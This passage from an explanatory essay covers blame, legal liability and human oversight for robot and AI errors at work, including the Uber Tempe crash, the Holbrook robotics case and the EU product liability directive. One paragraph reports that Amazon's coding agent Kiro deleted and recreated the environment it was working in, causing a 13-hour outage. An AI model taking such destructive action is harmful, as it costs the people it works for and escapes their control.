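The experiments only partly support the idea of a crumple zone. The bank studies fit it well, since people held a human more responsible merely because the teammate was an AI. But McManus and colleagues found that people blamed drivers and soldiers less as their involvement declined, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. Elish's own cases are famous disasters, so they cannot show how common the problem is. The problem may also affect some workers more than others. Stedtler and Leventi (2025)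 argue in *Who is responsible* that blame often follows power and social expectations. After a robot's error, they say, people may expect members of disadvantaged groups to repair the damage and blame them if they do not. Nobody has yet properly tested this philosophical argument, but it is plausible in a warehouse where the pickers have much less power than the people who bought the robots.

### The crash in Tempe

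On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

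Uber's software calculated 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving.

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. Vasquez's defence maintained that she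 was only listening to the programme and was checking work messages on another device.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent them from becoming complacent. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier, and managers rarely reviewed the video they had of operators at work. The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture at the company. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of the tests. Herzberg's family sued the state and the city for negligence, according to Medical Xpress' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* (2019).

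Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the operator, Vasquez, but not against Uber or anyone else. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

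The crash was not a case of Matthias's responsibility gap, because if anything too many people were responsible. The software had learned to classify objects from data, and nobody could have predicted exactly how it would classify Herzberg. But people at Uber had chosen the one-second delay, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and failed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It was easy to foresee that someone would do so on a city street at night.

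Elish's idea fits the criminal outcome better than it fits Vasquez. Someone in a moral crumple zone has little control, whereas Vasquez had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and about five seconds to use them. She was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber was also at fault, because it made her attention almost the only protection against software it knew was unfinished and didn't check whether she was paying attention. Yet only she was convicted. This doesn't mean the prosecutors thought Uber had behaved well. They had to consider whether they could prove a crime, and it is usually easier to prove that one person looked away than that a company's many decisions added up to an offence.

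### Discipline inside firms

Most mistakes involving machines at work never reach a prosecutor. The employer decides whom to discipline, although its own decisions may have contributed to the mistake.

In February 2026, news spread that an Indian AI start-up had dismissed a developer over code written by an AI tool. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup*, an AI-generated summary, the company had strongly encouraged its staff to use such tools, and the developer used one to meet tight deadlines. The code contained bugs, was harder to debug, and caused a major failure in the company's live system. The summary also mentions insufficient oversight, but it leaves out the facts that would matter most in judging the dismissal, such as whether the developer had tested the code and whether anyone else was supposed to review it.

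Amazon, a much larger company, had a similar public argument the same month. The Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025 began after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes. The agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an employee had broader access permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon also emphasised that the interruption affected a single service in one region.

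These accounts could both be true. The agent may have carried out the deletion, and a person may have been responsible for giving it the power to do so. But "user error" could refer to the engineer who ran the agent, to whoever set the permissions, or to the managers who let one person's agent change a live service without a second approval. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for this kind of access, which addresses the lack of a second approval. The company also sells Kiro to other firms, so it has a commercial interest in blaming the user.

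Colleagues may be no more understanding than employers. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* argues that co-workers may see an employee's use of AI as an attempt to avoid responsibility. That judgment would be especially unfair to someone whose employer had told her to use it.

Before disciplining anyone, an employer needs a way to decide who deserves blame. Matthias's first premise is a good starting point, because a person needs information to foresee a mistake, and authority and time to control it. People already seem to reason somewhat like this. According to *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, judgements of responsibility may reflect someone's authority and duties, what consequences they could foresee and whether they could have prevented the error. The table applies the three conditions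 to people from the Tempe crash and from the invented warehouse and shop-chain examples.

| Person | Information | Authority | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Available if she had watched the road | Could brake or steer | About five seconds |
| Uber's managers | Knew each car had one operator and could review the videos | Could restore the second operator | Months |
| Technician with the outdated map | Knew the racks had moved | Could update the map | About a week |
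| Picker hit at the corner | No warning | Could press the stop button | Almost none |
| Regional manager with forty recommendations | Only what the agent wrote | Could refuse to approve | A few minutes each |

Someone who meets all three conditions and does nothing deserves blame, as the technician does. The picker deserves none, because the picker had no time to press the stop button.

The information condition should cover what a person could easily have found out, or Vasquez could excuse herself by saying that she never saw Herzberg. But it should not cover what became obvious only afterwards. Stedtler and Leventi point out that people who know how something ended overestimate how predictable it was, so an investigator should reconstruct what the worker could see at the time. The authority condition should require real authority. A picker who may stop the robot but receives a warning whenever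 her pick rate falls has less authority than she appears to have.

If someone lacks one of the conditions, the employer should ask who took it away. The regional manager cannot investigate forty cases properly in an afternoon, so most of the blame for a bad approval belongs to whoever gave her that workload. She still deserves some blame if she never told anyone the task was impossible. This part of the test matters most when the employer is judging its own staff, because the people running the investigation may themselves be to blame.

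How much blame the Indian developer deserved depends on facts the summary does not provide. If the company set a deadline that left no time for testing and assigned nobody to review the code, it dismissed the developer largely for its own decisions. If the developer had time to test the code and released it without checking, some discipline was fair, but the managers who pushed the tool without arranging any checks should have been disciplined too.

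## Who pays for a robot's costly mistake

An employer may have to pay for an accident even if it finds that nobody was to blame. Who pays under the law depends first on who or what the robot harmed. Different rules apply to injuries to employees, injuries to outsiders and damage to the employer's own goods, and a single collision can cause all three.

### Injured employees

In the United States, an employee who is hurt at work normally claims workers' compensation, insurance that nearly every state requires most employers to carry. It pays for medical treatment and part of the lost wages, even if the employee was careless and the employer was not. It generally pays nothing for pain and suffering.

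In return for this modest but fairly certain payment, the employee usually loses the right to sue the employer, which lawyers call the "exclusive remedy" rule. The exceptions are narrow and mostly cover employers who injure someone on purpose. If a robot breaks a picker's ankle, the picker therefore can't normally sue the warehouse for negligence, even if it planned the aisles badly.

The rule does not protect other companies. The picker can still sue the robot's maker or the integrator that installed it for all her lost wages and for compensation for pain. If she wins, the workers' compensation insurer can usually reclaim what it has paid her. Her lawyers therefore have good reason to look for a fault in the machine or its installation, even if the employer's decisions did more to cause the accident.

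### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Its affiliate Flex-N-Gate had bought robots from the manufacturer FANUC and hired a Canadian integrator, Prodomax, to build assembly lines with them. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes how one of these lines killed her.

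Walls divided the line into six zones. During production, the walls were partly lowered so that robots could pass parts over them. To enter a zone, a technician had to press a button at its door and wait for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it, while the other zones kept running.

On 7 July 2015, a robot in zone 150 reached over the wall into zone 140, failed to pick up a misaligned hitch and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook went into zone 150 and then, for reasons nobody knows, climbed over the lowered wall into zone 140 instead of using its door. Because she hadn't opened the door, zone 140 was still running and the wall on its far side was still down. After she moved the jammed robot, the sensors apparently registered a fixture as empty when it still held a hitch, an error that a shift of four millimetres was enough to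 cause. A robot from zone 130 then brought in another part and crushed her head. Within hours, the line had a new program that shut down the whole line when anyone opened a door.

Ventra paid workers' compensation to Holbrook's husband, William, until April 2016, then stopped, arguing that she had been acting outside the scope of her employment. He complained to the state agency, and Ventra settled for $125,000, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's November 2020 opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

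He sued six other companies in March 2017. His eleven claims included negligence, defective design, defective manufacture and failure to warn. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* records that one robot maker left the case in August 2019, after the judge found that none of its machines had been involved. *It Wasn’t Me* (2019), an article by the law firm Butler Snow, points out that leaving early probably saved that company the high cost of exchanging evidence. Two FANUC companies left by agreement in 2021.

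Flex-N-Gate argued that William Holbrook's case failed whether or not it and Ventra were separate companies. If they were separate, it said, it was not liable for the actions of Ventra's staff. If they were one company, it was her employer, and workers' compensation was the only remedy. In 2020 the judge declined to end the case on this ground, because there was now evidence that Flex-N-Gate's own employees had helped to test and install the equipment.

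The main legal dispute was over whether the program that controlled the line was a product. William Holbrook argued that the program should always have shut down every zone at once, and that writing it differently was negligent. But Michigan law limits damages in product liability cases and does not allow a separate negligence claim over the same product, so he had to argue that the program was not a product. The companies argued that it was, and the judge agreed in September 2021. Under the statute, "any and all component parts" of a product are also products, and the line would not have moved without its program. This ended the case against Flex-N-Gate, because both sides accepted that it had neither made nor sold the line.

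Prodomax's other defence, that Holbrook had misused the line, was less successful. Nobody disputed that she had, but under Michigan law misuse shields a maker from liability only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that even when lowered, the walls were meant to stop people from crossing between zones. In zone 150 the lowered wall stood just 37 inches above a platform. The judge concluded that Prodomax had foreseen exactly what Holbrook did, and let four product liability claims against it continue. The judge did not decide whether the line was defective, and wrote that it was perhaps as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

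The ruling is only a federal judge's prediction of how Michigan's own courts would decide, since none of them had considered whether software is a product. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) notes that American courts have largely found that software is not a product, and that this decision may be an outlier. Treating software as a product does not always help an injured person. In many places it removes the need to prove carelessness, but in Michigan it limited the damages William Holbrook could recover unless he proved gross negligence.

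The case also shows that, under the exclusive remedy rule, the company that controls a production line may not be the one that pays the most for an injury there. Ventra employed Holbrook and ran the line every day, but it paid only a workers' compensation settlement. The company that had built the line and handed it over was left facing a potentially much larger bill.

### Injured outsiders

A lorry driver injured while making a delivery can sue the warehouse, because the exclusive remedy rule protects only the driver's own employer. The usual claim is negligence. The driver must show that the warehouse had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and caused the injury by that failure.

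An employer is liable for the carelessness of its employees at work. If a shift manager carelessly sends a driver through an aisle where robots are running and the driver is hurt, the warehouse has to pay. This rule does not cover the robot's own errors, because the law treats the robot as a tool. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, point out that negligence cannot meaningfully apply to a machine that only executes an algorithm. To claim negligence, the driver must therefore trace the accident to something a person did, such as setting the speed too high, skipping maintenance or ignoring warnings. If everyone took reasonable care, that claim fails, and the driver would need to show that the robot was defective.

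### Lost stock and lost time

When a robot's mistake harms only the employer, by damaging stock or stopping work, the employer's contracts largely determine who pays. A warranty is a seller's promise about its product, for example that a robot will stop for an obstacle two metres ahead. A buyer can claim for a broken warranty without proving that anyone was careless. However, commercial contracts often cap the seller's liability, perhaps at the price of the robot, and exclude lost profits. American courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, so if a cheap robot halts an expensive operation, the buyer may bear most of the loss.

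Suing outside the contract is difficult. Most American states prevent a business from using product liability law to recover purely financial losses, such as a day of lost sales. The rule is less clear for destroyed stock, which is property separate from the robot. Some courts allow the claim, and others hold that a business should have dealt with such an obvious risk in its contract.

A fraud claim can get around contractual limits, though fraud is hard to prove. In *FitzThors Engineering Inc v Kuka Robotics Corp* (2026), an integrator that had agreed to automate a customer's manufacturing sued a robot supplier for fraud over a sale of machinery. The judge only partly granted the supplier's request to dismiss the claims without a trial.

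Companies can also agree in advance to reimburse each other, which lawyers call indemnity. A Texas case that did not involve robots shows how long reimbursement can take. According to the opinion published by the Texas Judicial Branch, injured workers settled with two companies, S&B and Sunoco, in 2019. S&B and its insurers paid $4.35 million, and Sunoco's insurer, Zurich, paid $400,000. S&B and Zurich then sought reimbursement from Scallon, a company that had promised to indemnify S&B for Scallon's own share of any negligence. Scallon refused because it had taken no part in the settlement. Kennedys' *Texas Supreme Court holds that a proportional indemnification agreement can survive settlement* reports that Scallon won in two lower courts before the state's highest court ruled that the settlement had not automatically ended its obligation. An integrator that signs a similar clause could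 face a bill years after the injured person's claim is settled.

Insurers pay much of the cost in the meantime. A warehouse might have property insurance for its stock, business interruption insurance for downtime and liability insurance for injured visitors. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, as Zurich tried to do.

### The new European directive

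The European Union has changed its law more deliberately than American courts have. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under both the old and new rules, the maker of a defective product must compensate anyone the product injures, even if the maker was not careless. The new directive defines software as a product. Its preamble, in *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adds that this includes software supplied over the internet and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

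A picker injured in Rotterdam could claim against both the robot's maker and the supplier of its navigation software. An integrator also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If several companies are liable, the picker can claim the full amount from any of them, and their contracts cannot limit what they owe her. The companies then divide the cost among themselves.

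She must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. This can be hard if the evidence is in the company's logs and code. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a relevant safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because she would have to explain how an AI system works internally, she only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

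According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. But the directive excuses a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. A company could argue that nobody could have discovered the dangerous route its robot would learn. The injured person could reply that the defect was the robot's ability to learn dangerous routes, which any expert knew about. The injured person's argument seems stronger, because otherwise the preamble's sentence about unexpected behaviour would mean very little, but courts have yet to decide the point. Member states may remove the manufacturer's defence for some products.

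The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for work and purely financial losses such as downtime, and companies cannot claim under it. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves, so a worker who loses shifts because a scheduling program favours men would have to rely on other laws.

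Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law, and the rules cover products put on the market or into service from that date. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported in June 2026 that only Hungary had adopted its law. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Ireland had not yet published a draft. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, so those rules will apply to many robots for years.

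Britain is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases in which someone was at fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). It would also have helped businesses, unlike the product liability directive. One committee of the European Parliament considered it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced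 plans to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). The formal notice followed on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Claims outside the product liability directive therefore depend mostly on national law (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

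### A $300,000 loss in the warehouse

Suppose the mobile robot in the invented warehouse hits a rack at full speed. The rack collapses and destroys $300,000 of household goods, but nobody is hurt. The warehouse is in the United States, and the employer owns the goods. The employer's property insurance has a $25,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the employer bears. The employer's contract with the integrator caps the integrator's liability at $120,000 and excludes lost sales. The table shows who would probably bear the loss, depending on its cause.

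| Cause | Who probably bears the $300,000 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A defective sensor | Integrator $120,000, insurer $155,000, employer $25,000 | Whether the robot's maker owes more |
| A safety update the employer ignored | Insurer $275,000 and employer $25,000, or the employer alone | Whether the insurance covers poor maintenance |
| A picker who did not override the robot | Insurer $275,000, employer $25,000 | Whether the robot was also at fault |
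| A learned route that nobody could foresee | Insurer $275,000, employer $25,000 | Whether the learned route is a defect |

The defective sensor is the simplest case. The insurer pays the employer $275,000 and takes over its warranty claim against the integrator, whose contract caps what it owes at $120,000. In the table, all of that goes to the insurer, although some policies and state laws would let the employer recover its deductible first. The integrator may in turn have a claim against the robot's maker. The insurer could also sue the maker directly, since the maker did not sign the contract that contains the cap. Whether it would win depends on how the state's courts treat damage to a buyer's other property.

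The employer is in a much weaker position if it postponed the update for a month because it did not want to stop work, since it failed to take an easy step to prevent the loss. The old software may still have breached the warranty, but the integrator would argue that the employer's delay caused the damage. The insurer might also refuse to pay if the policy requires proper maintenance. But the integrator maintains this robot over a remote connection. If its contract required it to install safety updates, the employer's failure to answer an email would be a poor excuse for not installing them, and the integrator could again owe up to $120,000.

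The result could be different for an injury, at least in the European Union. If the robot was already defective when the maker sold it, the employer's delay would not reduce what the maker owed an injured picker. But if the danger came from a security weakness that appeared later, and the employer failed to install an update the maker had supplied, the maker would probably not be liable.

In the third case, the picker had three seconds to press the stop button but was reading her scanner. Even if she was careless, the employer bears the cost of mistakes its staff make at work, and property insurance normally covers them. In many states an employer can in principle sue a careless employee, but few pickers could pay $300,000, and some states limit what an employer may deduct from wages.

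A robot that hits a rack unless somebody stops it may well be defective, no matter how inattentive the picker was. In the Holbrook case, Prodomax could not defend itself by pointing to misuse it had foreseen, and the European directive's preamble treats a machine user's lack of concentration as foreseeable too. An operator's mistake can still protect a maker if it was the real cause. The State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Syron v. Ford Motor Co* (2025) summarises a case that Ford won because the deaths resulted from a driver's failure to put a vehicle in park. Most cases like the picker's would probably fall between these two cases. If the warehouse's contract divided losses by share of fault, as Scallon's did, and a court put 30% of the fault on the integrator, the integrator would owe $90,000.

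The hardest case is the one in which the robot has learned to cut between two racks. A negligence claim fails because everyone took reasonable care. A warranty claim depends on the warranty's wording. If the integrator promised that the robot would stay in its marked lanes, it broke that promise and owes up to $120,000, even if it could not have foreseen the route. If it promised only that the robot would work as described in the manual, and that description includes learning its own routes, it may not have broken any promise.

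American courts have little experience with such claims. The insurer could argue that the route was a design defect because the maker should have limited what the robot could learn. If that argument fails, the loss stays with the insurer and the employer.

### Proposals for new rules

One proposal is strict liability, under which a maker would pay for any accident its robot causes. It would go further than most product liability law, because the victim would not have to prove a defect. The maker would pay even if the accident resulted from a route the robot had learned, and would therefore have a strong incentive to prevent dangerous learning.

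The main objection to holding a robot's maker liable is that other people would have less reason to be careful. An employer that expects the maker to replace its damaged stock may postpone updates or run robots through crowded aisles. Lawmakers could address this by reducing or refusing payment to careless claimants. The economist Steven Shavell proposed, for automated vehicles, that liable parties pay damages to the state instead of the victim. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would then have little reason to sue.

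Guerra and colleagues propose a rule they call "manufacturer residual liability". An operator or victim whose negligence causes an accident bears the loss. If both were careful, the maker pays. Parisi, in *Liability or no liability?*, emphasises that the maker would be liable even without a defect or malfunction. The rule would give operators and victims a reason to take care, since they would then avoid the loss, and makers a reason to improve their robots, since they would pay for the remaining accidents.

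The economists support this with a model in which a maker spends *r* on research and the expected cost of accidents is (*wz*/*r*)*pL*. Here *L* is the loss from an accident, *p* is a probability that falls as the operator and the victim take more care, *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, and *z* is how much the victim does things that expose them to it. Doubling the spending on research therefore halves the expected cost of accidents.

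If the operator and victim are careful, the maker's total cost is *r* + (*wz*/*r*)*pL*. This is lowest when *wzpL*/*r*² = 1, where another dollar of research would prevent one dollar of accidents. Suppose accidents would cost $4 million if the maker spent $1 million on research, $2 million if it spent $2 million, and $1 million if it spent $4 million. The totals are $5 million, $4 million and $5 million, so the maker should spend $2 million. In the model, that amount is also best for society. The maker would not have this reason to spend it if it paid for none of the accidents.

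The economists acknowledge that careful operators might use robots too much under this rule, because they would not pay for accidents. The proposed solution is for makers to charge by use, which robots can record. The rule would also do little to influence a maker that has gone bankrupt, and the model excludes robots that operate without any human control. The model also treats the maker as a single company, so it does not settle how a robot's maker, integrator and software supplier should share the bill.

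The main objection is that makers would gain by proving that somebody else was careless. Guerra and colleagues consider this an advantage, because makers would build robots that record evidence of negligence. But they also count ignoring a robot's alerts as negligence. A maker could design a robot that issues hundreds of alerts a day, knowing that the operator will miss some and that each missed alert might shift the cost of an accident to the operator. The operator would then bear the cost much as the person in Elish's "moral crumple zone" bears the blame. Courts could prevent this by asking whether a reasonable person could have acted on the alert, but they would have to ask in every case.

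The rule would not clearly help with the $300,000 loss either. It covers victims who are separate from the operator, but the warehouse both operated the robot and owned the stock. The rule would fit better if the goods belonged to a shop that stored them there. The case for changing the law is weaker when a business loses its own goods, because it can insure them or pay extra for a warranty that covers learned behaviour. A passer-by knocked down by a delivery robot, by contrast, had no chance to negotiate beforehand.

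One radical proposal is to make the robot itself liable by giving it legal personality. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". Such a robot could own money or insurance to compensate victims. Victims might then not need to work out which company had made the mistake. This liability could encourage safety only through the people who fund the robot, for instance if a bad safety record raised its insurance premiums.

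The main objection to making a robot a legal person is that the companies that make or use it could limit their own liability. If a warehouse robot with a $50,000 fund caused a $300,000 loss and no company was liable, the owner of the goods would bear the remaining $250,000. Lawmakers could require a larger fund, but requiring the maker or employer to buy insurance for the same amount would protect victims just as well without making the robot a person.

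## When does a person really oversee a machine?

When a robot makes a mistake, whether anyone deserves blame, and sometimes who pays, depends on whether a person could have prevented it. Employers therefore often assign someone to watch the machine. Human oversight means that a named person can notice, understand and correct what a machine does. Naming someone is easier than making sure she can do this, since she may be too tired or busy to notice a problem, or have no control that would fix it.

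### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can do something that changes the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
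- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, so she must be alert and free to act.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

The shift manager in the invented warehouse could fail any one of these four conditions while meeting the other three. Suppose the robot has started to cut a corner where pickers walk. She may see the danger and want to stop the robot, but her stop command no longer reaches it. Or the command may work, but her map still shows last week's rack positions, so the route looks safe. The command and map may both be fine, but she is in the eleventh hour of a double shift and her mind has wandered. Or she may be alert and see what is happening, but let the robot run because her bonus depends on the number of orders shipped.

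On this account, a person is morally responsible when she has power, knowledge and self-control. The manager with the bonus has all three, so she is responsible for a collision even though her oversight is ineffective. The manager whose stop command doesn't work is not responsible, and blaming her would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The conditions come from philosophical argument, not experiment, and they are vague about how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because the power an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot needs a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking may be enough. But an employer could exploit the vagueness by claiming that a poorly informed overseer knows enough. Sterz and colleagues also discuss critics of human oversight, who want evidence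 that people can oversee machines before anyone relies on them to do so.

An experiment on drones suggests that causal power can conflict with safety. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations and had seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one to choose from. Two options were enough to preserve people's feeling of responsibility for a crash, while a single option reduced it. But decisions improved significantly only when one option was left, and the software had in effect decided.

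In the nine rounds that the researchers scored, the simulated AI always left the correct action available, so the participants had no chance to catch it in an error. Catching errors is the main reason to have an overseer, so the result does not show that the human was unnecessary.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that the decline was clear after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

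Researchers disagree about the cause. An overseer may become worse at telling a real fault from ordinary variation, she may become more reluctant to report a fault she is unsure about, or she may stop looking. Klein and Feltmate note that recent work has challenged the first explanation. The cause matters in a warehouse because a manager who sees a robot wobble and keeps quiet might speak up if she faced no penalty for false alarms, but that would not help a manager who never noticed the wobble.

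Performance does not always fall with time. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to monitor a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether its actions followed a rule. Their judgements were about 90% correct and did not get worse, though they responded about a quarter of a second more slowly after a 92-second wait than after an 8-second one, and blinked more as the session went on. But the accuracy figure leaves out the changes to which participants gave no response, about a tenth of the total, and missed signals are what an employer should worry about most. The participants also had a break halfway through and never waited much more than a minute and a half for something to happen, while a night-shift overseer may wait for hours.

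People can also rely too much on a machine while awake. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer that alerted them to important events. When the computer gave no alert for an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without the computer, although both groups had the same gauges.

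Professional experience reduces people's tendency to accept a machine's mistakes but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists were right in about 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For the inexperienced ones, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

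Over-reliance is partly reasonable. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who works with a reliable system can sensibly turn her attention to other tasks, and that she learns to be careless if nothing goes wrong for a while. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes the extreme case, in which systems fail once in ten million hours and their operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its overseer worse at catching the remaining errors.

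One remedy is to have people form a judgement before they see the machine's. The regional manager with forty dismissals to approve could read each attendance record and decide before opening the agent's recommendation, although this would take time she does not have. Sterz and colleagues report that delaying people's decisions in a similar way seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, but that people like such systems less.

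### Lost skill and slow recovery

An overseer who rarely does the work may lose the ability to do it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

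Skill is also of little use until the person knows what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This knowledge is called situation awareness, and someone who has been thinking about something else has to rebuild it. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after an automated system handed control back to them, whereas Uber's operator in Tempe had about five seconds.

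Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested how much experience helps people supervise a robot. They asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. In each, the robot ran into trouble, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage, and the participant could step in once by marking a point for it to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

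The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The experts and intermediate participants helped the robot cover more ground than it did alone. The novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13), and some of them made things worse. Yet they rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experts' 6.8. The intermediate participants rated theirs at only 4.17, perhaps because they knew enough to see what could go wrong.

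In one tunnel system, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake there was to choose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and few participants noticed. People seem to be better at spotting a robot that has stopped than one that is moving in the wrong direction.

The study is small, and only 19 participants rated their confidence. The statistical analysis also seems to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Still, an employer should not take a new overseer's confidence as evidence of competence. Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. That would relieve them of constant watching, but a robot can only ask about problems its software detects, and the software may not register cutting a corner as a problem.

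### How many robots one person can watch

An overseer who is competent with one robot may be overwhelmed by twenty. Her limit, the fan-out, depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula from earlier research that amounts to this:

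fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot can run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The overseer spends a minute on each robot in turn, and when she finishes with the tenth, the first needs her again.

In this arrangement, she can't take a break, write a report or spend two minutes on a difficult case without making a robot wait. The arrangement also assumes that the robots need her in an orderly sequence. If the nine minutes and the one minute are only averages and both vary randomly, as in a standard queueing model, requests bunch together. A robot then waits about two minutes on average before she starts on it, even though she is idle for about a sixth of the time. With five robots, the average wait is about half a minute.

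Alarms can also coincide because robots in one building share a network, a floor and often the same software. If a network fault stops all ten at once, the last one waits nine minutes. The wait is just an inconvenience if the robots are safe standing still. But if one is blocking a fire exit, the overseer has to identify it before she can deal with it first.

Measured fan-outs vary widely with the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study of simulated search robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. But in a search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), the fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. By the formula, each robot took up about 43% of the operator's time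 with planning and about 60% without it.

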